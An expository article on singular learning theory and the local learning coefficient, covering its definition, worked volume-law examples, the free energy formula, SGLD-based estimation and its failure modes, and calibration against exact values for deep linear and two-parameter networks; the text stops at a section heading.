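# The local learning coefficient and other instruments derived from singular learning theory

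## Singular learning theory and what the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameter settings can give exactly the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the 1990s onwards, with students and collaborators, using tools from algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, written λ, which describes how much of the parameter space lies close to a best fit. The theory covers neural networks, to which many theorems of classical statistics do not apply. Since 2023, researchers have estimated a local version of λ at successive points in a network's training and used the resulting curve to divide the training into stages.

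Experiments are needed to tell whether such stages line up with what a network has learned. λ itself can be understood from its definition and some fairly elementary calculation, and it helps to do that calculation before looking at any real network.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(y|x,w). For every input x and every setting of the parameters w, it assigns probabilities to the possible outputs y. In a neural network, w is the list of all d weights and biases, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(y|x,w) over the n examples in a dataset. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole data distribution. The theory concerns the geometry of L, though in practice only Lₙ can be computed.

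A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution φ(w) over parameters. After n examples, the posterior density at w is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w))φ(w). Lower loss raises the density, and this effect strengthens as n grows. But a region of parameter space can also have high posterior probability because it is large, meaning that it contains many parameters with tolerable loss. Much of singular learning theory is about how to measure this kind of size.

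Classical statistics measures it with the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[ ∂ᵢ log p(y|x,w) · ∂ⱼ log p(y|x,w) ].

For a direction v in parameter space, vᵀI(w)v is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the parameters move along v. If it is zero, small steps along v leave the predictions unchanged to first order. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if no two parameters give the same distribution and vᵀI(w)v is positive for every w and every nonzero v. Any other model is singular. In a regular model, the posterior becomes approximately Gaussian around the single best parameter as data accumulate.

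Neural networks fail both conditions. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights and the bias going into the unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) used this symmetry to derive a linear relation among the derivatives of the network's output for each hidden unit, so the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

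In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet said the theory is necessary because degeneracy (the extent to which parameters can vary near a point with little or no effect on the loss) differs from one region of parameter space to another. Daniel Filan had raised roughly the objection that if every network has the same rescaling symmetries, one could factor them out and do classical statistics on what is left. Murfet agreed that rescaling alone would be a "boring technical thing".

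A network with two weights shows that whether the set of perfect parameters is smooth can depend on the data as well as the architecture. Let the network's output be w₂w₁x. If the correct output is always 0, the population loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect parameters form a cross made of the two axes. At the centre of the cross, moving along either axis keeps the loss at zero but moving diagonally increases it, and no change of coordinates will turn the cross into a smooth curve. If the correct output is instead x, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², and the perfect parameters form a hyperbola, which is smooth.

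### Why parameter counts and curvature fail

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard way to penalise complexity in Bayesian model selection, scores a model by nLₙ at its best fit plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, where the logarithm is natural and lower scores are better. Murfet and colleagues point out that this criterion would almost never select a deep network. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images has a penalty of about 5.4 million. A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a total loss of about 115,000 and hardly any penalty, so it scores better than any network of that size, however accurate.

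The derivation of the BIC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic bowl and computes the bowl's volume from the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If any direction is flat, the determinant is zero and the computed volume is infinite, so the derivation fails.

Other statistics of the Hessian avoid the infinity but lose information in a different way. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, note that the trace and the largest eigenvalues measure the curved directions and ignore the degenerate ones. The rank gives the number of degenerate directions, but it does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises like the fourth power from one in which it does not rise at all. Lau and colleagues also repeat an objection from a 2017 paper by Dinh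 and others that the doubling and halving of ReLU weights changes Hessian-based measures of flatness, even though the network still computes the same function.

### The volume law, worked by hand

Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than L(w₀) + ε. As ε shrinks to zero, this volume obeys the law

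V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive integer, the multiplicity. The law goes back to Watanabe, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. They call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so there is a lot of room near the minimum: the point is highly degenerate.

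In one dimension, if the loss is w², it is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval is 0.0002 long for the quadratic loss and 0.02 long for the quartic, a hundred times as long. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval does not shrink as ε decreases, so w contributes 0 to λ.

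Steepening the quadratic from w² to 100w² raises the second derivative from 2 to 200 and shrinks the interval to 0.2ε^(1/2), a tenth of its previous length at every ε. This changes the constant c but leaves the exponent at 1/2. On a plot of log V against log ε, λ is the slope of the line, and changing the curvature only shifts the line up or down. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin, which would suggest that a gentler quadratic has a lower λ. The same reasoning answers the ReLU objection. Lau and colleagues show that any smooth and smoothly invertible change of variables multiplies the volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which cannot affect the exponent.

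When the loss is a sum of terms in separate coordinates, the exponents add. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ is below ε whenever each term is below ε/2, and it cannot be below ε if either term exceeds ε. The low-loss region therefore contains one rectangle and fits inside another, both with area proportional to ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4), so λ = 3/4. By the same rule, a sum of d independent squares has λ = d/2, which is the general value for regular models and the source of the d/2 in the BIC. In the minimally singular case, where the loss is a sum of d′ squares and the other coordinates are unused, λ is d′/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss.

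Products behave differently. Take w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁| < √ε / w₂². For |w₂| smaller than ε^(1/4) this is no restriction, since the right-hand side exceeds 1. For larger |w₂| the permitted width in w₁ is 2√ε / w₂². Integrating over w₂ gives

V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

For small ε the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4. The factors taken alone have exponents 1/2 and 1/4, and the smallest exponent determines λ for the product. Hoogland and colleagues compare this loss with w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/2. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both losses, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them.

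The logarithm in the volume law appears when factors tie for the smallest exponent. In the cross-shaped example from the two-weight network, the region where w₁²w₂² ≤ ε has area 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε) on the same square, so the exponent is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

Real losses are more complicated than simple sums or products, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, guarantees that suitable changes of variables always turn the loss, piece by piece, into a product u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), with a volume factor u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). The LLC, λ, is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and pieces. For example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²), with volume factor |u|, so h = 1, k = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This agrees with the area of a disc of radius √ε, which is πε, where the exponent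 of ε is 1. The theorem also explains why λ is always rational. *Dead Directions* (2026) notes, however, that for the losses of typical neural networks the resolution exists but nobody can practically compute it.

### How to read the number

Lau and colleagues interpret the LLC in terms of information. Suppose one wants to specify parameters near w₀ precisely enough that the loss is within ε of its minimum. When m = 1 and ε is already small, halving ε requires λ additional bits. At a minimum with an LLC of 50, for example, each halving requires 50 more bits of precision in total across all the weights.

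In singular models λ can be far below d/2, and 2λ need not be a whole number. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a network with five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters, for which a regular model would have λ = 10.5. With data from a target network that used all five units, counting the directions that change the function suggested 8, but their sampling estimate was about 0.56. They had no exact value to compare it with, so the estimate is best taken as evidence that the loss is far from quadratic there. They also report that the estimate rose with the complexity of the target, from 0.53 with three active units to 0.54 with four and 0.56 with five. The theory predicts a rise, but most of the standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.03, about as large as the total difference.

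The LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within a particular model, so a low LLC does not imply that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues, replying in part to a 2023 criticism by Joar Skalse, constructed a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a trivial function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model implements the identity, the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, where it implements the lookup table, the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table therefore has a much lower LLC than the identity, even though it is the more complex function. Lau and colleagues call their example contrived, since the weights of a real network do more than interpolate between two ready-made functions. They suspect that the LLC may track a more intrinsic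 kind of simplicity in neural networks, but they have not shown that it does.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main result connects this geometry to the Bayesian posterior. For a region of parameter space around a local minimum, the free energy is

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

with the integral running over the region. The region's share of the posterior probability is proportional to exp(−Fₙ), so a low free energy means a large share. For large n,

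Fₙ ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the minimum and λ its LLC. (Strictly the first term contains the training loss at that point, and there are smaller terms: −(m−1) log log n and a part that stays bounded as n grows.)

We can roughly derive the second term by first factoring exp(−nL) out of the integral. The remaining integrand is close to 1 where the loss exceeds its minimum by much less than 1/n, and negligible where the excess is much greater. The integral is therefore approximately the volume V(1/n), which by the volume law is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives the λ log n term. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula reduces to the BIC.

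The term nL is smaller for more accurate regions, and λ log n is smaller for more degenerate ones. Because n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases. Suppose region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, while region B has loss 0.05 and λ = 20. B fits better, but its good parameters occupy a much smaller share of the space.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
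|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 34.5 = 134.5 | 50 + 138.2 = 188.2 |
| 2,325 | 232.5 + 38.8 = 271.3 | 116.3 + 155.0 = 271.3 |
| 5,000 | 500 + 42.6 = 542.6 | 250 + 170.3 = 420.3 |

At 1,000 examples the posterior odds favour A by more than 10²³ to 1, even though its loss is twice that of B. The odds are even when 0.05n = 15 log n, or n / log n = 300, which happens at about n = 2,325. They shift abruptly around that point, from nearly 80 to 1 for A a hundred examples before it to nearly 80 to 1 for B a hundred examples after.

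Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, state the general condition for a crossing, which is that n / log n equals the increase in λ divided by the decrease in loss. They note that this approximation omits bounded terms, which depend partly on the prior and are poorly understood. If these terms add 5 to the free energy of B in the example above, the crossing shifts from 2,325 to about 2,440. The formula also holds only for large n, and the theory doesn't specify how large n must be for a given model, so a crossing at a few dozen examples is much less trustworthy than one at a few thousand.

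The theorems also assume that the loss is analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point), which is not strictly true for ReLU networks. They further require "relatively finite variance", which holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

λ also governs how well a Bayesian predicts. If she averages her predictions over the whole posterior, and the model can represent the truth, her expected error on new data (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) is λ/n to leading order. The result does not carry over to a single trained network. For a single best-fitting parameter, Murfet and colleagues explain, a different constant takes the place of λ, and in singular models it is generally larger.

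### Crossings as a model of stages

A model with many local minima can go through many crossings. Early on, the posterior concentrates in a region with high loss and low λ. As data accumulate, it stays there for a while, then moves over a short span of n to a region with lower loss and higher λ, and this pattern can repeat. Researchers following Watanabe call this sequence the singular learning process. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior tightens around one point.

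Some regions never hold most of the posterior at any sample size. Say the example also includes a region C with loss 0.03 and λ = 40. Moving from B to C raises λ by 20 and lowers the loss by 0.02, so C overtakes B when n / log n reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. The posterior passes through A, B and C in order. But if C had λ = 25, it would overtake A at about 2,200 examples, before B could, and B would never hold most of the posterior. Chen and colleagues show that in a sequence of crossings, the reduction in loss per unit of added λ must be smaller at each crossing than at the one before.

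The two-term formula also restricts how λ can change at a transition. If one region has both lower loss and lower λ than another, it has lower free energy at every n, so the preferred region never switches. Any transition that the two leading terms produce must therefore increase λ as loss falls. The smaller terms leave some latitude, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, but a decrease in λ at a transition needs an explanation beyond the two leading terms.

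Hoogland and colleagues model the training of real networks on this process. They estimate the LLC repeatedly during training, treat a plateau in the resulting curve as the counterpart of a posterior staying concentrated in one region, and define a stage as the period between two plateaus. However, training by gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and no theorem supports the analogy they draw between the two.

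### From 1995 to developmental interpretability

The theory is much older than its use on large networks. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), a review by Watanabe, cites work as early as his 1995 conference paper on neural networks with singular Fisher information matrices. Lau and colleagues date the definition of the learning coefficient to his 2001 paper. Over the following years he and others, including Miki Aoyagi and Keisuke Yamazaki, calculated or bounded the coefficient for small networks, mixture models and Boltzmann machines, one model family at a time. Watanabe published a book on the subject with a Tokyo press in 2006. His *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) became the standard reference. In 2013 he added a criterion for estimating the free energy by sampling. Few people outside his circle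 studied the learning process that the theory describes.

In 2020, Murfet, Wei and colleagues argued to deep learning researchers that neural networks are singular and that their singularities partly explain why such large models can generalize. They also admitted that nobody could estimate λ for a modern network. In July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) built on this argument to propose a research programme that would study networks over the course of training. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the programme's aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of capabilities, particularly dangerous ones. Such tools required a number that could be computed from a network's saved weights, and in the same year Lau and colleagues provided a sampling procedure for estimating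 the LLC.

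## Estimating the coefficient, and testing the estimate on deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by perturbing the weights in a particular random way and recording how much the loss rises on average. This avoids measuring volumes, which can't be done directly in a large network. Drawing random points near a minimum and counting those with low loss would fail, because in a million dimensions almost none of them would have low loss. The justification for the procedure comes from Watanabe's 2013 criterion for the free energy, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

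### From the free energy to an average loss

Solving the free energy formula for λ at the minimum w\* gives (Fₙ − nLₙ(w\*)) / log n, which Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator. Nobody can compute it for a large network because Fₙ is the logarithm of an integral over all the weights.

To get around the integral, multiply the loss inside it by a positive number β, the inverse temperature:

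Fₙ(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

At β = 1 this is the ordinary free energy. A smaller β flattens the posterior and has, to leading order, the same effect as reducing the number of examples from n to nβ. The free energy formula then becomes

Fₙ(β) ≈ nβLₙ(w\*) + λ log(nβ).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to β. On the left, the derivative is the average of nLₙ(w) over the flattened posterior. On the right, it is nLₙ(w\*) + λ/β. Rearranging gives the estimator:

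λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)).

An average is much easier to approximate than an integral because a sampler can estimate it. The WBIC uses β = 1/log n. At this temperature, λ/β equals λ log n, so the average of nLₙ(w) matches the free energy to leading order. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states Watanabe's theorem that, under the theory's usual conditions, the estimator's bias vanishes as n grows when β = β₀/log n, for any positive β₀.

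The theorem concerns a closed region around the minimum. Lau and colleagues replace the boundary of that region with a pull towards w\*, so that the sampler draws from the localized posterior, whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

They argue that the average loss still matches the free energy of this modified problem, but they only conjecture that the coefficient in that free energy equals the LLC. A random term in their expansion also adds an error of roughly 1/√(2λ log n) relative to λ. If the random factor in that term is about one, the error at n = 1,000,000 examples is about 2% for λ = 100 and 19% for λ = 1.

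### A check by hand

Take a single weight with loss w^(2k) and write t for nβ. The sampler draws w with density proportional to exp(−t w^(2k)). Substituting w = t^(−1/(2k)) u shows that the integral of this density is a constant times t^(−1/(2k)). The average loss is minus the derivative of the logarithm of that integral with respect to t, which is 1/(2kt). Therefore

t · E[loss] = 1/(2k),

which is the exact coefficient from the volume law: 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴. It holds at every temperature. Steepening the quadratic to 100w² changes nothing, because the samples crowd closer to zero by just enough to keep the average loss the same.

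When a loss mixes powers of w, the estimate depends on t. For 0.001w² + w⁴, the exact coefficient is 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. At t = 10,000, however, the samples spread out to where the quartic term dominates, and the estimator returns about 0.27. It returns 0.50 only at much larger t, such as 10¹⁰. The temperature therefore sets the scale at which the estimator probes the loss, and the estimator can treat a direction with very slight curvature as more degenerate than it is.

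### The algorithm

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. One chain runs as follows.

1. Start at the checkpoint w\* and compute its loss.
2. Draw a minibatch of m examples, compute its loss L_m(w) and gradient at the current weights, and record the loss.
3. Change the weights by Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + η, where ε is the step size and η is Gaussian noise with variance ε in each weight.
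4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ.

The noise drives the weights away from the checkpoint, while the gradient and the pull towards w\* bring them back. If many directions are degenerate, the weights can move far without much increase in loss, and λ̂ is low. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, since computing the gradient already produces the loss.

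### Settings and failure modes

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. A quadratic loss aw² shows why. If we ignore the pull, each step multiplies w by 1 − εta and adds noise of variance ε. The chain settles at a variance that makes the estimator return 1/(2 − εta) instead of 1/2. When εta is 0.1, the estimate is 0.53. When εta is 1, the estimate is 1, twice the true value. When εta is 2 or more, the chain never settles. The procedure's first failure mode is divergence, in which the estimate comes out too high or the numbers overflow.

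If the steps are too small, the chain does not converge before it stops. Since the chain starts at the minimum, its average excess loss starts at zero and rises. After T steps it has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − εta)^(2T) of its final value. With εta = 0.001, this is 63% after 500 steps and 98% after 2,000. A chain that stops early therefore underestimates the coefficient. A network has both steep and shallow directions, and a single step size ε small enough for the steepest may leave the shallow ones far from converged.

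To detect this, Lau and colleagues plot the recorded loss and wait until it is flat, warning that even a slow upward drift can mean serious underestimation. They also borrow a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that uses the gradient over the full dataset and rejects some moves to correct numerical errors. They calculate the probability that MALA would accept each move, but reject none, and recommend a step size that keeps the average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Their text advises a larger step when acceptance falls below this range, which must be a slip, because larger steps increase the error that lowers acceptance.

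The remaining failure is that the chain escapes to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint. The average loss then drops below the starting loss, and λ̂ becomes negative, which the LLC can never be. This can happen when the checkpoint is not near a local minimum, as is common in the middle of training, and occasionally even when it is. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger localization strength γ make escape less likely, but the chain then explores less of the surroundings.

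If γ is too large, the estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose n is a million and β = 1/log n, so that t is about 72,000. With γ = 100, the estimate for w² is 0.4997, very close to the true value of 0.5. For w¹⁶ the true coefficient is 0.0625, but the estimator returns about 0.000015, because the pull keeps w within a few tenths of zero, where the loss is negligible. The pull therefore distorts the estimate most in the most degenerate directions. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10 for troublesome cases, although they used 100 for a small language model and for a digit classifier.

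Running several chains reduces the random error and reveals some problems, since chains that give different estimates cannot all be right. But if every chain is too short, they will all give the same underestimate. Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws for the language model and four chains of 400 steps for the digit classifier. The inverse temperature β also varies in practice. For the language model, they set it to 1/log 100, where 100 was the number of sequences in a training minibatch. Estimates made with different settings are therefore hard to compare, even for the same network.

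### Calibration on deep linear networks

Testing the procedure requires networks whose LLC is known exactly. The largest available are deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. They output W_M···W₂W₁x, where each Wⱼ is a weight matrix, so they can compute only linear maps. But many choices of matrices give the same product, and the geometry of the loss is singular. The smallest example is the network w₂w₁x, whose perfect parameters form a cross.

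In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any depth. It uses only the widths of the layers and the rank of the target map, meaning the number of independent directions in its output. For two 10×10 matrices, which have 200 weights, it gives 50 if the target has full rank and 37.5 if the target is always zero. A regular model with 200 weights would have a coefficient of 100. For ten 10×10 matrices and a zero target, the formula gives 27.5, even though the network has 1,000 weights. Lau and colleagues found the same decline with depth when they applied the formula to random networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

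For the calibration, they generated networks in six size classes, with random depths and widths. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, gave each matrix a random lower rank. Each network's own outputs served as the correct answers, so its weights were a perfect solution. All runs used γ = 1 and minibatches of 500, and the estimates used only the last 10% of each chain.

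| Approximate weights | Hidden layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Examples n | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
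| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values in every size class. They were also close when Lau and colleagues first trained the networks by gradient descent and then sampled around the solution they reached, as people do in practice. The paper shows the relative errors only in a plot, without averages, so it's hard to express the agreement as a percentage.

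Estimates are less accurate when the same sampler settings are used for many different networks. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each size class, and some chains diverged. In the remaining chains, the MALA acceptance probabilities varied widely, with a tail of low values that Lau and colleagues take as a sign that the estimates may be poor. Larger networks also needed smaller steps and therefore longer chains.

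Another weakness of the comparison is that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, and the solution under test may have a larger one. In the example of two 10×10 matrices with a zero target, setting W₁ to zero and W₂ to any invertible matrix gives a perfect solution. Near that point the loss grows quadratically with the 100 entries of W₁ and stays at zero if only W₂ changes, so the LLC is 50, while the formula gives 37.5. An estimate of 37.5 there would match the formula exactly on the plot but be a quarter too low. Lau and colleagues did not expect the LLC to vary much between perfect solutions, but acknowledged that they did not know.

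Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, reported the same calibration and stressed that the estimator had previously recovered known values only for toy models with two parameters. They also tested a small nonlinear network, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD and MALA gave nearly identical estimates throughout. This is good evidence that minibatches add little error at that size, though both samplers would share any error from the pull or the temperature.

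In another test, Furman and Lau used the ReLU rescaling symmetry to rescale two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate didn't change. However, they set each layer's step size by hand to compensate, so the test gives little evidence about a sampler without that adjustment. They also followed deep linear networks through training, treating each checkpoint's own outputs as the correct answers so that the checkpoint counted as a minimum. They found that λ̂ rose as the loss dropped and the rank of the learned map grew. They concluded that nobody can establish the estimate's accuracy for large nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive more exact values.

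### Which sampler works best

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the weakness in the comparison by calculating the exact LLC at the solution under test. They used a 2024 analysis by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi of the geometry of a deep linear network's perfect solutions. "Special" solutions have the smallest possible LLC, which Aoyagi's formula gives directly. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, and finding their LLC involves solving a series of integer optimization problems. This limited the tests on generic solutions to networks of about 10,000 weights, while the tests on special solutions went up to 100 million.

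They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. Two, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt to recent gradients. RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large. This addresses the problem of steep and shallow directions described above. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum to the weights' motion.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant share of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less variation between networks, and they more often ranked a pair of networks in the correct order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns estimates orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, whereas AdamSGLD's estimates become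 less accurate gradually.

The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. Estimates from RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were too high at generic solutions, with smaller variance. This matters even to someone who tracks only changes in λ̂ during training, because the bias may change as degeneracy does. Plain SGLD could exaggerate the drop in the coefficient when training moves to a more degenerate solution.

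Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of single attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) in a real language model, a four-layer transformer. RMSPropSGLD was again more stable, giving consistent curves over training when plain SGLD did not. With too large a step, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without any obvious warning. No exact values exist for this model, so the trial can't show that RMSPropSGLD's estimates are correct.

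No theorem explains why this estimation method works. The standard convergence results for SGLD assume, roughly, that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N ≥ 2. They cite a 2011 result that the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

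The loss w⁴ shows how a chain can diverge. Without noise, a step takes w to w − 2εtw³. If |w| is greater than 1/√(εt), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than before, and the next step overshoots by more. If t is 72,000 and εt is 0.001, this threshold is about 32, while typical samples stay within 0.1 of zero. A chain that starts at the minimum is very unlikely to reach the threshold in any practical number of steps. This may be why local sampling succeeds where the global theory predicts failure, but Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the explanation as an open problem. They note that their experiments, which use the Gaussian pull instead of a closed region, also fall outside the conditions of Watanabe's theorem.

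### Exact values for two-parameter models

The LLC can also be computed exactly for some singular models other than linear networks. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes it for any two-parameter model whose loss behaves like a polynomial near the point of interest. The algorithm repeatedly changes coordinates until the LLC can be read off from the powers in the polynomial, and they prove a bound on the number of changes.

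They applied it to small networks that use a power as the activation function and the same weight matrix in every layer. For the squaring activation, it compared with SGLD as follows.

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
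| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate SGLD produced was too low, including those for networks with cubic and quartic activations, and sampling failed numerically on three of the deepest networks. These results are much worse than those for linear networks, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings for every network: five chains of 10,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵. With five layers, the loss grows like the 62nd power of the distance from the starting point in most directions, so it is very flat near that point. A free random walk with these settings typically travels about 0.3 in each coordinate, which is probably too short to reach the places where the loss starts to rise. Longer chains might remove much of the error. The table shows that an untuned sampler can be wrong by a factor of four and still rank five models correctly.

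The same algorithm could eventually help test estimates in larger networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose freezing all but two of a model's weights and, where the loss has a suitable polynomial form, comparing the exact coefficient for those two with an estimate obtained by sampling.

### Evidence where no exact value exists

The remaining evidence for ordinary networks is indirect, and one kind is repeatability. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3.3 million parameters from ten different seeds and obtained very similar estimates. They also trained a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters 80 times with each of two optimizers, and all the estimates were on the order of 1,000. These results show that the procedure is precise, but they don't rule out a consistent bias. The chains for the digit classifier had only 400 steps, compared with at least 10,000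 in the linear calibration, so the true LLC could be well above 1,000.

A more demanding test is whether λ̂ moves in the direction theory predicts. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks regions of low free energy, found solutions with lower estimates than ordinary gradient descent did, as predicted. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even in runs whose training loss had reached zero. They repeated each condition with five seeds, kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of experiments, and removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand.

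Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared λ̂ with a quantity that requires no sampling. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which a model is better if it lets someone transmit the data in a shorter message. The sender first transmits an approximate description of the model and then the data, encoded using the model's probabilities. A finer description shortens the encoded data but is itself longer. The total is shortest when the error is about 1/n. Describing a model to that precision takes a length of about λ log n, for the same reason that this term appears in the free energy. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code keeps the total excess length to λ log n at leading order, if the examples are independent and the model can represent their true distribution.

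The theorem suggests that networks with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Their methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher λ̂ were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relation between λ̂ and compressibility in bits was linear over a large part of training.

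Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on λ̂ at a scale where nobody knows the true LLC. It is much better evidence that λ̂ can be used to compare checkpoints than that its absolute values are correct. A linear relation can have any slope, so an estimator that always returned a tenth of the true LLC would pass the same test. The two measurements are also not fully independent, since both involve perturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises.

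## What the estimate means in the middle of training

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the population loss. But to divide training into stages, researchers apply the estimator to checkpoints throughout training, most of which are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues concede in an appendix that their checkpoints typically violate the conditions in the LLC's definition. The sampler still returns a number at each checkpoint, but what that number measures depends on how steep the loss is there and on two sampler settings, the pull and the temperature.

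### Checkpoints above the nearest minimum

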